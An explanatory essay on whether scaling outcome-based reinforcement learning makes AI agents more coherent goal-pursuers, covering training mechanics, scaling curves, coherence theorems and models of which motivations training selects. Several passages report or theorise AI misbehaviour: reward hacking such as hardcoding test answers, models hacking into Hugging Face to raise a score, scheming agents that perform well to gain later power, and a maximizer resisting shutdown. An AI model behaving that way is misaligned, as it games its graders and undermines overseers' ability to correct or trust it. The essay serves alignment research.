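# Does scaling outcome-based reinforcement learning make AI agents pursue goals more coherently?

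## How outcome-based reinforcement learning trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. For decades, researchers used it mostly on games and robots. Companies that build large language models now use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate human writing fluently by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning can then turn the model into an agent, a system that takes on a task, runs commands, reads their output, and continues until it finishes or its budget runs out.

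Outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces whatever a model did in attempts whose final result scored well. Since 2024, AI companies have used increasing amounts of computation for this training and applied it to increasingly long tasks. An old picture of advanced AI is the maximizer, a system that picks whichever actions most advance a single goal. Training that selects for results looks like a natural way to produce one. Whether it does is an empirical question, but the experiments are hard to interpret without knowing what the training changes in a model and what it leaves open.

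The model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. An episode is one training attempt at a task, from its start until the reward arrives. A rollout is the full record of that attempt, with every token and tool result in order. A grader scores the attempt, and could be, for example, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) or a second model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment during training.

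In earlier reinforcement learning on language models, an episode was one prompt and one reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training agents, where the model acts many times, observes only part of its surroundings and gets its main reward when it completes the task. Some set-ups add smaller rewards for progress.

### One update, step by step

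A widely used version of the method is group relative policy optimization. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the models that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, and one round goes like this:

1. The current policy attempts the same question several times. It draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. DeepSeek took 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.
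2. The grader scores each attempt. DeepSeek's graders compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and gave a further reward for correct formatting. They ignored whether the reasoning was any good.
3. The algorithm turns each reward r_i into a weight, called the advantage, by comparing it with the rest of the group: A_i = (r_i – mean) / (standard deviation).
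4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that the tokens of attempts with positive weight become more probable and those of attempts with negative weight less probable. Two brakes, a cap on how much credit any one change in probability can earn and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the step small.
5. Training moves on to new questions, with the adjusted policy making the attempts.

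DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps on the first of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task, of which two pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433, the square root of the average squared deviation (0.1875). Each success therefore gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets –0.25 / 0.433 = –0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its weight would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns only from tasks it passes sometimes but not always. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found it best to drop groups with all-zero weights from the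 calculation, and to permanently remove any problem once the model solved it 90% of the time.

The same weight applies to every step in an attempt, so if a successful agent spent forty steps on a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the fix. Useful steps are reinforced more on balance only because, over many attempts, they appear more often in successes than in failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues call the problem of working out which step in a long sequence helped "critical and largely unsolved".

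Each training update makes some actions more likely and others less likely, without specifying a goal for the model to pursue. The prompt may name a task, and engineers design the algorithm to raise the expected reward, but the grader's rule stays outside the network and affects the weights only through one number per attempt. A fixed habit, a plan to do what the user asked and a good guess about the unit tests would all receive the same reward if they produced the same tokens. The training record alone is therefore not enough to determine what a trained agent is aiming at, if it is aiming at anything.

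### What "scaling" can mean

"Scaling up" reinforcement learning can mean increasing any of at least five quantities, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect goal pursuit in the same way.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used for the model's attempts at tasks and for the updates based on them. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, more compute meant more practice on the same 53,000 or so maths problems, with no new kinds of task.

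The number of environments is the number of task settings in which the agent trains. Environment diversity also depends on how much those settings differ. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, complain that researchers use "environment scaling" for three separate things: collecting more attempts, adding tasks under fixed rules, and adding settings whose rules differ. They define an environment by its rules, which determine what actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Two environments with different code count as the same if an agent could not tell them apart by any sequence of actions. By that standard, a thousand web shops with different stock but identical buttons add little diversity.

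Increasing the number of training environments has large measured effects. In *Agent-World* (2026), raising the number from 0 to 1,978 lifted the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the steepest gains before 500. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that training on only 10 environments made an agent much worse, probably through overfitting, while 100 and then 526 made it better. In both cases the larger sets were presumably also more varied, so these results don't separate the effect of number from the effect of variety. Training can also vary the harness, which is the software that wraps a model, gives it tools and manages its memory. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats harness variety as a separate dimension, since an agent can train in a thousand environments through a single harness.

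Episode length is how long an attempt runs before it receives a reward. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, progress was slower at first, but the eventual performance ceiling was higher. Longer episodes also provide less feedback relative to their length. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In the example above, where a quarter of attempts pass, each grade carries about 0.8 of a bit. Ord estimated that episodes on the most difficult tasks run to a million tokens or more. Partial credit can provide somewhat more information, and Ord concedes that a limit on information does not measure what a model learns. Still, he guesses that such training deepens the skills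 it targets but does little for breadth. If he is right, that would count against the training producing a goal that carries over to every kind of situation.

The last factor is model size. Khatri and colleagues found that a much larger model surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Two released models usually differ in most of these factors at once. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, less than a month after version 1.1. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes much more training compute on coding tasks, more diverse environments, extensive training on long tasks, and joint training with a new harness. If version 1.2 pursued its goals more persistently than 1.1, nobody outside Meta could say which change was responsible. Checkpoints from a single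 run are better evidence because the model's size and starting point stay fixed, but other settings can still change during the run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200 of its run, and performance jumped at that step.

### How far more compute goes

The best-known estimate of how much performance improves with reinforcement-learning compute is also Ord's, from *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on a maths competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. On one chart, letting the finished model think 100 times longer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. On the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice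 as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord also estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need a million-fold increase. That figure rests on older estimates of how thinking time trades off against pretraining, and it is much the less reliable of the two. Ord concluded that the easy gains came from a tiny starting base and would end after another factor of 10 or 100.

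Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, advises taking the 10,000 "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a handful of points on one company's charts, and they also depend on the algorithm. The recipe of Khatri and colleagues gives a slope more than twice as steep as the standard group-based method does. Doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten from four to two, reducing 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI cautions that this comparison comes from far smaller runs than OpenAI's.

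Later in 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) showed success rates rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, with steady gains on tasks outside the training set. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reported the same shape over many thousands of steps. The gains continued, but they followed the logarithmic relationship Ord had assumed, in which each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute already used by a constant factor.

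The line may also bend. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, R = R_0 + (A – R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B), where C is compute, R_0 the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has been reached and B the steepness. Different training recipes had different ceilings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs, then trained to step 350 to test them. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts held up well for maths and much less well for coding and planning. After a year of testing, the finding that each further gain takes more compute has held up, but there is little reason to trust the particular number. All of these curves measure how often a model succeeds, which can increase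 without any change in how consistently it pursues a single goal.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A grader only approximates what its designers want, so training can reward behavior they did not want. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as graders for its reasoning tasks. People confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking. Reward hacking means taking actions that score well but that the designers did not intend, while reward-seeking means conditioning behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a note from December, shows that each can occur without the other.

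The classic case of reward hacking without reward-seeking is a boat in a video game. Its designers wanted it to win a race, but the score came from hitting targets on the way, so the trained boat went in circles hitting the same targets. It had no concept of a grader. Meinke describes the reverse case, reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a coding agent could pass its unit tests by hardcoding the expected answers but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the shortcut. The agent behaves exactly as intended, but it does so because of what it believes about the grader.

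When the situation changes, a policy like the boat's repeats its trick where the familiar cues recur, while a competent reward-seeker behaves well as long as it expects competent grading and may stop when it doesn't. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have done it in pursuit of a high score. Meinke also holds that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Researchers have been able to test this second claim experimentally since 2026.

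### Two accounts of the result

According to the maximizer account, an agent behaves as it does across situations because it plans toward a single goal. If this is right, an agent in an unfamiliar setting should still pursue the same goal, using means that did not appear in any training episode.

The heuristic-policy account attributes the behavior to many habits, each tied to particular situations, rather than to a single goal. If it is right, an agent in an unfamiliar setting should act on whichever habits the setting triggers, even when those habits serve different ends.

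An agent that seeks reward might be pursuing a high score as its single goal, or it might have many separate habits, including one of checking for graders that coding tasks trigger.

Cheng and colleagues offer some early evidence on what the updates do. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16, though the original model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in so small a sample. Their explanation is that training mostly shifts weight among strategies the model already has, and that the shift spreads to other questions according to how similar they are. This spread can help or harm performance,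 and the same maths training moved two different models in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if an agent were a bundle of habits. But these questions had one right answer, so an agent with a fixed goal would also settle on the method that works. The result is therefore better evidence about an agent's methods than about its goals.

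## What counts as coherent goal pursuit

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a formal version of the maximizer. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when an agent's choices can pass for maximization. They looked at choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities, and laid down four axioms:

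- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

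They proved that an agent satisfies all four if and only if its choices fit a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. Such an agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is EU(L) = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + …, where p_i is the probability of outcome x_i. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that we can start from utilities and work out what the agent should prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. An observer of an AI agent usually has to start from preferences, because the observer can record the agent's choices but not its utilities.

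Suppose a coding agent can leave a program fully fixed, partly fixed or broken, and prefers them in that order. We can set the utilities of the best and worst outcomes at u(fixed) = 1 and u(broken) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed partial fix and a gamble with a 60% chance of a full fix and a 40% chance of a broken program, then u(partly fixed) = 0.6. We can then predict that it will turn down the gamble if the chance of a full fix is 50% and accept it if the chance is 70%. The agent needn't calculate anything to choose this way. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize" expected utility.

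The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them costs money. Suppose the agent prefers layout B of a program to layout A, C to B, and A to C, and will spend a dollar of computing time on each switch. It starts with A and pays to move to B, then to C, then back to A. It is now three dollars poorer with the same layout it started with, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating the cycle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay widely read among AI safety researchers, opens with circular preferences like these, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) is a book on the subject.

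Some writers on AI risk infer that a sufficiently advanced agent will avoid such losses, so it will look like an expected-utility maximizer, so it will probably seek power and resist shutdown. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem supports the start of this argument. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes agents that already satisfy its axioms, and doesn't show what happens to agents that don't. In the layout example, only agents with intransitive preferences incur losses. An agent violates completeness if it cannot rank two layouts, even after a small improvement to one of them. If it therefore always keeps the layout it has, it never ends up back where it started at a loss.

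### Why any behavior maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the more basic objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so learning that an agent maximizes one gives no evidence about whether it has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents this objection and then a reply.

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose a utility function U scores complete histories of the world, including everything the robot observes and does. U is 1 if every movement in the history is the one the robot's mechanism would produce at that point, and 0 otherwise. The robot always scores 1, the maximum, so it perfectly maximizes U. The same method can make the agent that paid three dollars count as coherent. If it values "layout A after passing through B and C" above "layout A left alone", it paid for an outcome it preferred.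 Its choices look foolish only if we treat the two as the same outcome.

Shah's robot twitches until its battery dies, but a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its battery and prevent anyone from switching it off. The two might behave identically as long as nobody touches the battery, so someone who saw only their undisturbed behavior could not tell them apart.

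The *Comment* accepts all this but argues that calling a system a maximizer is still informative when it is a good way to predict what the system will do. A chess program is easier to predict by asking which move would win than by working through its code by hand. But a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as a program that models the whole world, considers every possible movement, and selects the one with U = 1. The second program is much longer, and the extra length doesn't improve its predictions because whoever wrote U already had to know the robot's behavior.

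The claim that an agent maximizes something is testable only if we restrict which goals count. We have to name the goal before looking at the behavior, and the goal has to be simple enough to state in less space than a list of what the agent does. "Win the game" and "make the tests pass" both qualify. If such a goal predicts what an agent does in a situation nobody has yet observed, we have learned something about the agent.

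Shah was not satisfied with this as an argument about danger. Many people without technical training can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter defended the definition, replying that it should also cover mice, which behave like agents but aren't dangerous, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimizer. That seems right, so we need to ask which goal a training run produces, how strongly the system pursues it and in which situations, rather than just whether the system is goal-directed.

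### Six properties under one word

A survey by the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) shows how differently people can interpret "coherence". Five people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning ranked 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities included animals, famous people, organizations and machine-learning models. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. But the raters agreed well about intelligence and differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they might have been answering different questions.

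They probably were. The instructions worded the question in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well that behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". An entity that wants one simple thing rates well on the first wording, while one with complicated wants whose parts still cooperate rates badly on the first and well on the last.

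For AI agents it helps to separate six properties:

1. Directedness at a given goal is the degree to which we can predict behavior by assuming that the agent is trying to reach that goal. It always needs a named goal, and later formulas turn it into a score.
2. Consistency of preferences is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one ranking of outcomes or, when the choices involve gambles, one utility function.
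3. Consistency of errors is the degree to which an agent that fails a task fails it the same way on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured its opposite, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts.
4. Persistence is continuing toward a goal through time, obstacles and distractions within one task.
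5. Temporal reach is how far into the future the outcomes lie that influence an agent's present choices.
6. Sameness of target is the degree to which one goal predicts the agent's behavior across different situations.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and ordinary cases show why we shouldn't.

An agent can be persistent without having temporal reach, and the reverse. A simple thermostat set to 20 degrees is strongly directed at that temperature and will run the heating all night if a window is open. But it has no temporal reach, because it responds only to the current reading and never warms the house ahead of a cold front. A person who draws up a thirty-year savings plan in January, drops it in March and draws up another the following January is responding to outcomes decades away, but with hardly any persistence. So if a coding agent stays on task for forty hours, we can't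 conclude that its choices respond to anything beyond the next item on its list.

Consistent errors are even weaker evidence of a goal, because a system that isn't trying to do anything can make them. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a broken model giving the same answer to every question would count as extremely "coherent" on the measure of Hägele and colleagues, and so would a rock. One of the study's authors agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a task and a way of scoring the rock's performance.

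Conversely, a skilled poker player's behavior can vary while serving a single goal. Predictable players lose at games like poker, so the best strategy involves randomizing, and the player's moves and losses differ from game to game. Every move serves the goal of winning, but someone who looked only at the variation would call the player erratic.

A chess engine is about as goal-directed as anything we can build, and it looks many moves ahead, but its goal concerns only the game. More memory would help it win, yet an ordinary engine doesn't try to shut down other programs on the computer to get it. A language model might likewise play chess to win, write code to pass tests and chat to please the user. It could score highly for directedness in each setting without having a common goal across them. To show that it has one, a researcher would have to state a single goal in advance and show that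 it predicts the model's behavior in all three settings. One candidate is getting a high score from whoever is grading.

Preferences can be consistent without serving a single goal. If a person who is raising two children, restoring a boat and writing a history of the town trades off time and money among these projects consistently, a single utility function with a term for each project will fit the choices. No money pump will work on this person, even though the projects don't serve any larger goal. An investor who wants only money can still have inconsistent preferences. The investor might buy a fund described as having a 90% chance of success but refuse the same fund described as having a 10% chance of failure, and no single ranking of the options fits both choices.

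The maximizer account requires both directedness and sameness of target, plus enough temporal reach to plan. The heuristic-policy account can easily explain the other properties. A fixed habit can produce the same error repeatedly, a habit of retrying after every failure can look like persistence, and a large set of well-tuned habits might produce consistent preferences in the situations they were trained on. Evidence that training increases one of these other properties is therefore only indirect evidence for the maximizer account, even if the increase is large.

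### Relative and absolute coherence

Organizations often become less unified as they become more capable. In the LessWrong discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one participant largely agreed with the judgments in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. On this view, Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do vastly more. The participant proposed two terms to distinguish these facts.

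"Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could work together after small rearrangements. A company with two teams unknowingly building the same tool has low relative coherence, since one conversation between them would save half the work. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to coordinate many parts, such as thousands of people to launch a product or hundreds of steps to finish a proof.

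The same participant gave the example of an infant, who has perhaps five possible actions and coordinates them rather well to get fed and get to sleep. An adult can do far more, but also fails to do far more that would be possible with a little reorganization. Another example is a student who learns a theorem from a textbook well enough to solve the exercises. The student has become better at mathematics, but may not see how the theorem relates to others or where else it would be useful. Learning the theorem does no harm to the student's other knowledge, but the theorem isn't connected to much of that knowledge yet.

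A toy calculation shows why growth tends to have this effect. Suppose each skill an agent has is worth 1 unit, and each pair of skills it has learned to coordinate is worth a further 0.1. An agent with 5 skills has 10 pairs, and if it coordinates them all it achieves the maximum of 5 + 1 = 6 units. With 100 skills there are 4,950 pairs, and the maximum is 100 + 495 = 595. If the agent has coordinated only a tenth of those pairs, it achieves about 150. Its relative coherence has fallen from 100% to 25%, while its output has risen 25-fold. This happens because a new skill is useful at once, but connecting it to other skills takes further work, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of skills.

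Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this possibility in 2023, describing an entity's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. Effectiveness can therefore rise while the fraction falls. This weakens the conclusion Sohl-Dickstein drew from the survey, that we should worry less about superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. A nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, may well behave more coherently than a human being, but humans are still much more dangerous to other species.

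Fixing poor coordination also takes effort that an agent could spend on something else. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a capable agent may get more of what it wants by acting now with somewhat disorganized parts than by organizing them first. The same participant thought this would change for an agent with unbounded goals, like a maximizer's. An agent with more to gain later has more reason to get its parts working together early. If so, low relative coherence in today's agents is some evidence that they lack unbounded goals, though it could also mean that they can't yet reorganize themselves.

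Not everyone in the discussion thought the distinction mattered for AI. One objection was that solving a new problem means combining many solved ones, which requires sustaining a long line of reasoning, and that AI companies deliberately train for this. The objection is persuasive about absolute coherence, which outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards directly, because a long attempt passes only if its steps add up to the required result. The pressure on relative coherence is much weaker, because a pointless detour doesn't reduce an agent's reward if it still passes the tests within its budget.

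## Why training might or might not favor one general goal

An agent that trains on a single task has no use for a goal that extends beyond it. If every episode posed the same chess puzzle, a memorized sequence of moves would earn the same reward as a desire to win. The case for expecting a general goal therefore depends on variety, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that trains on many different tasks keeps meeting situations for which it has no suitable habit.
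2. In those situations, a strategy that works everywhere scores better than habits that each fit one kind of task.
3. Keeping a goal in mind and working out how to reach it is a strategy that works everywhere.
4. Updates strengthen whatever came before a high score, so the general strategy gains from every task, while each habit gains only from its own.
5. More training on more varied tasks therefore leads the agent to rely more and more on one goal.

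*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which tendencies reinforcement learning strengthens, supports the point about generality by comparing reinforcement learning to pretraining. Each text that a language model trains on strengthens its memory of that text, but also strengthens general rules that help it predict many other texts. Over the whole of training, the general rules are strengthened more, and larger models learn more general ones. The comparison makes it plausible that varied training favors general tendencies, but there could be many of them, and they needn't be goals, since rules of grammar and arithmetic aren't.

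### Turner's objection

In a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner challenged a related assumption, that an agent trained with reward will end up wanting reward. He argued that reward instead "chisels" patterns of computation into the network, and that many of these patterns operate only in particular contexts.

Turner gives the example of a rule that makes a robot run a grabbing routine when it sees trash near the center of its view. If grabbing trash brings reward, training strengthens the rule. The rule doesn't refer to reward, so a robot could follow it without any notion of reward.

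The reward also doesn't determine which pattern the agent learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin, since either policy would have earned full reward.

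Turner seems to be right about the mechanism, but reasoning about the grader is also a pattern of computation. If an agent sometimes asks itself what the grader will check, and those attempts score better, training will strengthen that habit just as it strengthens the rule about trash. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model of this process, acknowledges that even an endless training run might produce only a look-up table of good actions for each environment. It also reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in real training without anyone intending it. So Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must produce agents that want reward, but it doesn't show how often training will produce them.

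### Which motivations does reward select?

The behavioral selection model is an attempt to compare the competing predictions within one framework. It treats an agent as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its behavior and can gain or lose influence. Some of these patterns are motivations, which push the agent toward actions it expects to lead to a particular result. The essay uses the word broadly enough to include "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket", so an agent can have thousands of motivations without being anything like a maximizer.

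We draw a diagram of causes and effects to predict which motivations will spread. In the essay's example, a coding agent gets reward for each test it passes, plus a score from a second model. For each candidate motivation, we ask what an agent with that motivation would do, and whether doing it would give the motivation more influence over the agent the company releases. An agent that only wants to pass correct tests will do well, but it will miss the reward it could have earned by satisfying tests that contain mistakes. Training therefore favors the motivation the developers intended slightly less than some alternatives.

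Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit:

- Reward-seeking, or seeking something very close to reward, such as influence over the released agent.
- Scheming, in which the agent wants something that lies beyond training and scores well so as to be in a position to get it later.
- A "kludge", which is a patchwork of motivations that each apply in some contexts and together earn the maximum reward.

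The heuristic-policy account predicts a kludge, while a reward-seeker with one goal across all its tasks would fit the maximizer account. Both kinds of agent can earn full reward, so to choose between the accounts we have to ask which kind is easier for training to find and which copes better with tasks it hasn't seen.

The essay gives reasons for and against expecting training to favor one general goal. Whenever an agent in a new environment knows what would score well but has no habit of doing it, training will strengthen the more general motivation. A single goal may also take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives. On the other hand, habits are faster than reasoning from a goal, although an agent with a goal can use habits too. Developers may also use only a few types of grader, in which case one motivation per type would be enough.

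That last point seems important for claims about scale, because a company could train an agent in a thousand environments and still grade nearly all of them with unit tests. The essay cites an Anthropic study of a model that tended to reward hack when coding but behaved well in ordinary chat.

It had learned different aims for different settings, as a kludge would.

Reward also acts only on what an agent tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration therefore determines which motivations are evaluated during training. Many current models probably finish training without discovering reward hacks that would score well, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. Small initial differences can also grow. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's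 starting point strongly affects the result of training.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, meaning an agent's own deliberation about what it wants. An agent that noticed its habits working against each other might reorganize them around one aim, even if no reward had ever favored doing so. A comment under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the model also has difficulty with agents that keep learning after release, because the training that selects their motivations is then no longer clearly separate from the deployment in which agents act on them.

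### The Price equation

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an exact equation for how patterns that correlate with high reward spread in language models. The result was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations.

Give each response a trait score s, which could be 1 if the response mentions the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over all the responses the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Let ω be a response's relative fitness, which is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait level is

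ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term, called selection, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more probable. The second term, called transmission, covers cases where the same response gets a different trait score after the update. That can happen if we measure something inside the network. For traits we can read off the text, such as whether a response mentions the grader, the second term is zero because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

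Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a prompt:

| Response | Trait score | Probability before | Relative fitness | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.275 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The trait level starts at 0.50. The average of ω times s is (1.5 + 1.1) / 4 = 0.65, and the average of ω is 1, so the covariance is 0.65 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.15. The trait level therefore rises by 0.15 to 0.65, which matches the sum of the new probabilities of A and B. If A and D had the trait instead, the average of ω times s would be (1.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.50, and the trait level wouldn't change.

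This calculation doesn't depend on why A and B did well. Mentioning the grader might have helped the model find the answer, or the model might mention graders more often when it is being careful, and the care alone led to the answer. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training changes its frequency anyway. So if talk of goals or graders becomes more common during training, we can't infer that the goals are causing the success.

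The researchers first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended on a hidden quality. The trait had no effect on reward, but the researchers controlled how it correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread.

Next they trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong one. The equation's running total closely matched the measured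 change in sycophancy.

This is a useful check that researchers can estimate the terms from samples, but it is a weak test of a theory because the equation is true by definition for a fixed trait. We can calculate ω only after the update, so to forecast which traits will spread, we need further assumptions about how skills develop and carry over between tasks.

### A race between local skills and reward-seeking

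*Physics of RL* supplies some. It sorts every attempt into one of two classes, according to whether the agent reasons about getting reward. In a given environment, the expected reward is

R = p·g + (1 – p)·h,

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, g is its average reward when it does, and h is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls h the "local skill", because it comes from habits that may not be of use anywhere else. The difference g – h is the skill gap.

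As the log-odds of p increase, R rises at a rate of p(1 – p)(g – h), which is the pressure toward reward-seeking. If the skill gap, g – h, is 0.2, the pressure at p = 0.01 is 0.0099 × 0.2, or about 0.002. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, about 25 times stronger. A rare way of thinking therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it works better.

Meanwhile the local skill is improving. The toy model assumes that each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and at p = 0.01 the agent uses its local skill in 99% of attempts. The model also assumes that both skills can reach the same maximum. If the local skill gets there first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading. If reward-seeking becomes common before then, it gets most of the practice and the local skill stagnates. Reward-seeking can become dominant in a single environment if it starts with a large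 enough advantage or if the agent gets better at it unusually quickly.

Adding environments can favor a general strategy over local habits, which are useful in only one environment, because practice with a general strategy can carry over to other environments. If 10,000 updates are divided evenly among 10 environments, each local habit gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 10. In both cases, all 10,000 updates can reinforce a general strategy that carries over perfectly.

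Real transfer would be imperfect. Suppose an update to the general strategy in one environment has a tenth of its usual effect in each of the others. With 10 environments, the strategy gets the equivalent of 1,000 + 9 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,900 updates in each. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10 + 999 × 10 × 0.1 = 1,009. That is fewer updates than before, but the strategy's advantage over the local habit has grown from about 2 to 1 to about 100 to 1. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would get 10 updates per environment, the same as the local habit, and variety wouldn't help it.

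The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the "critical diversity". The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number by roughly the same factor. The relationship looked much the same in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in similarity, with less carrying over between less similar ones.

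But the simulations' results depended mostly on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over at least as well as direct skills do. To test them, the post proposes training small language models with a known skill gap, measuring how much carries over, and checking whether the race turns out as predicted. It also lists simplifications that are probably false, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps an agent that does think about reward.

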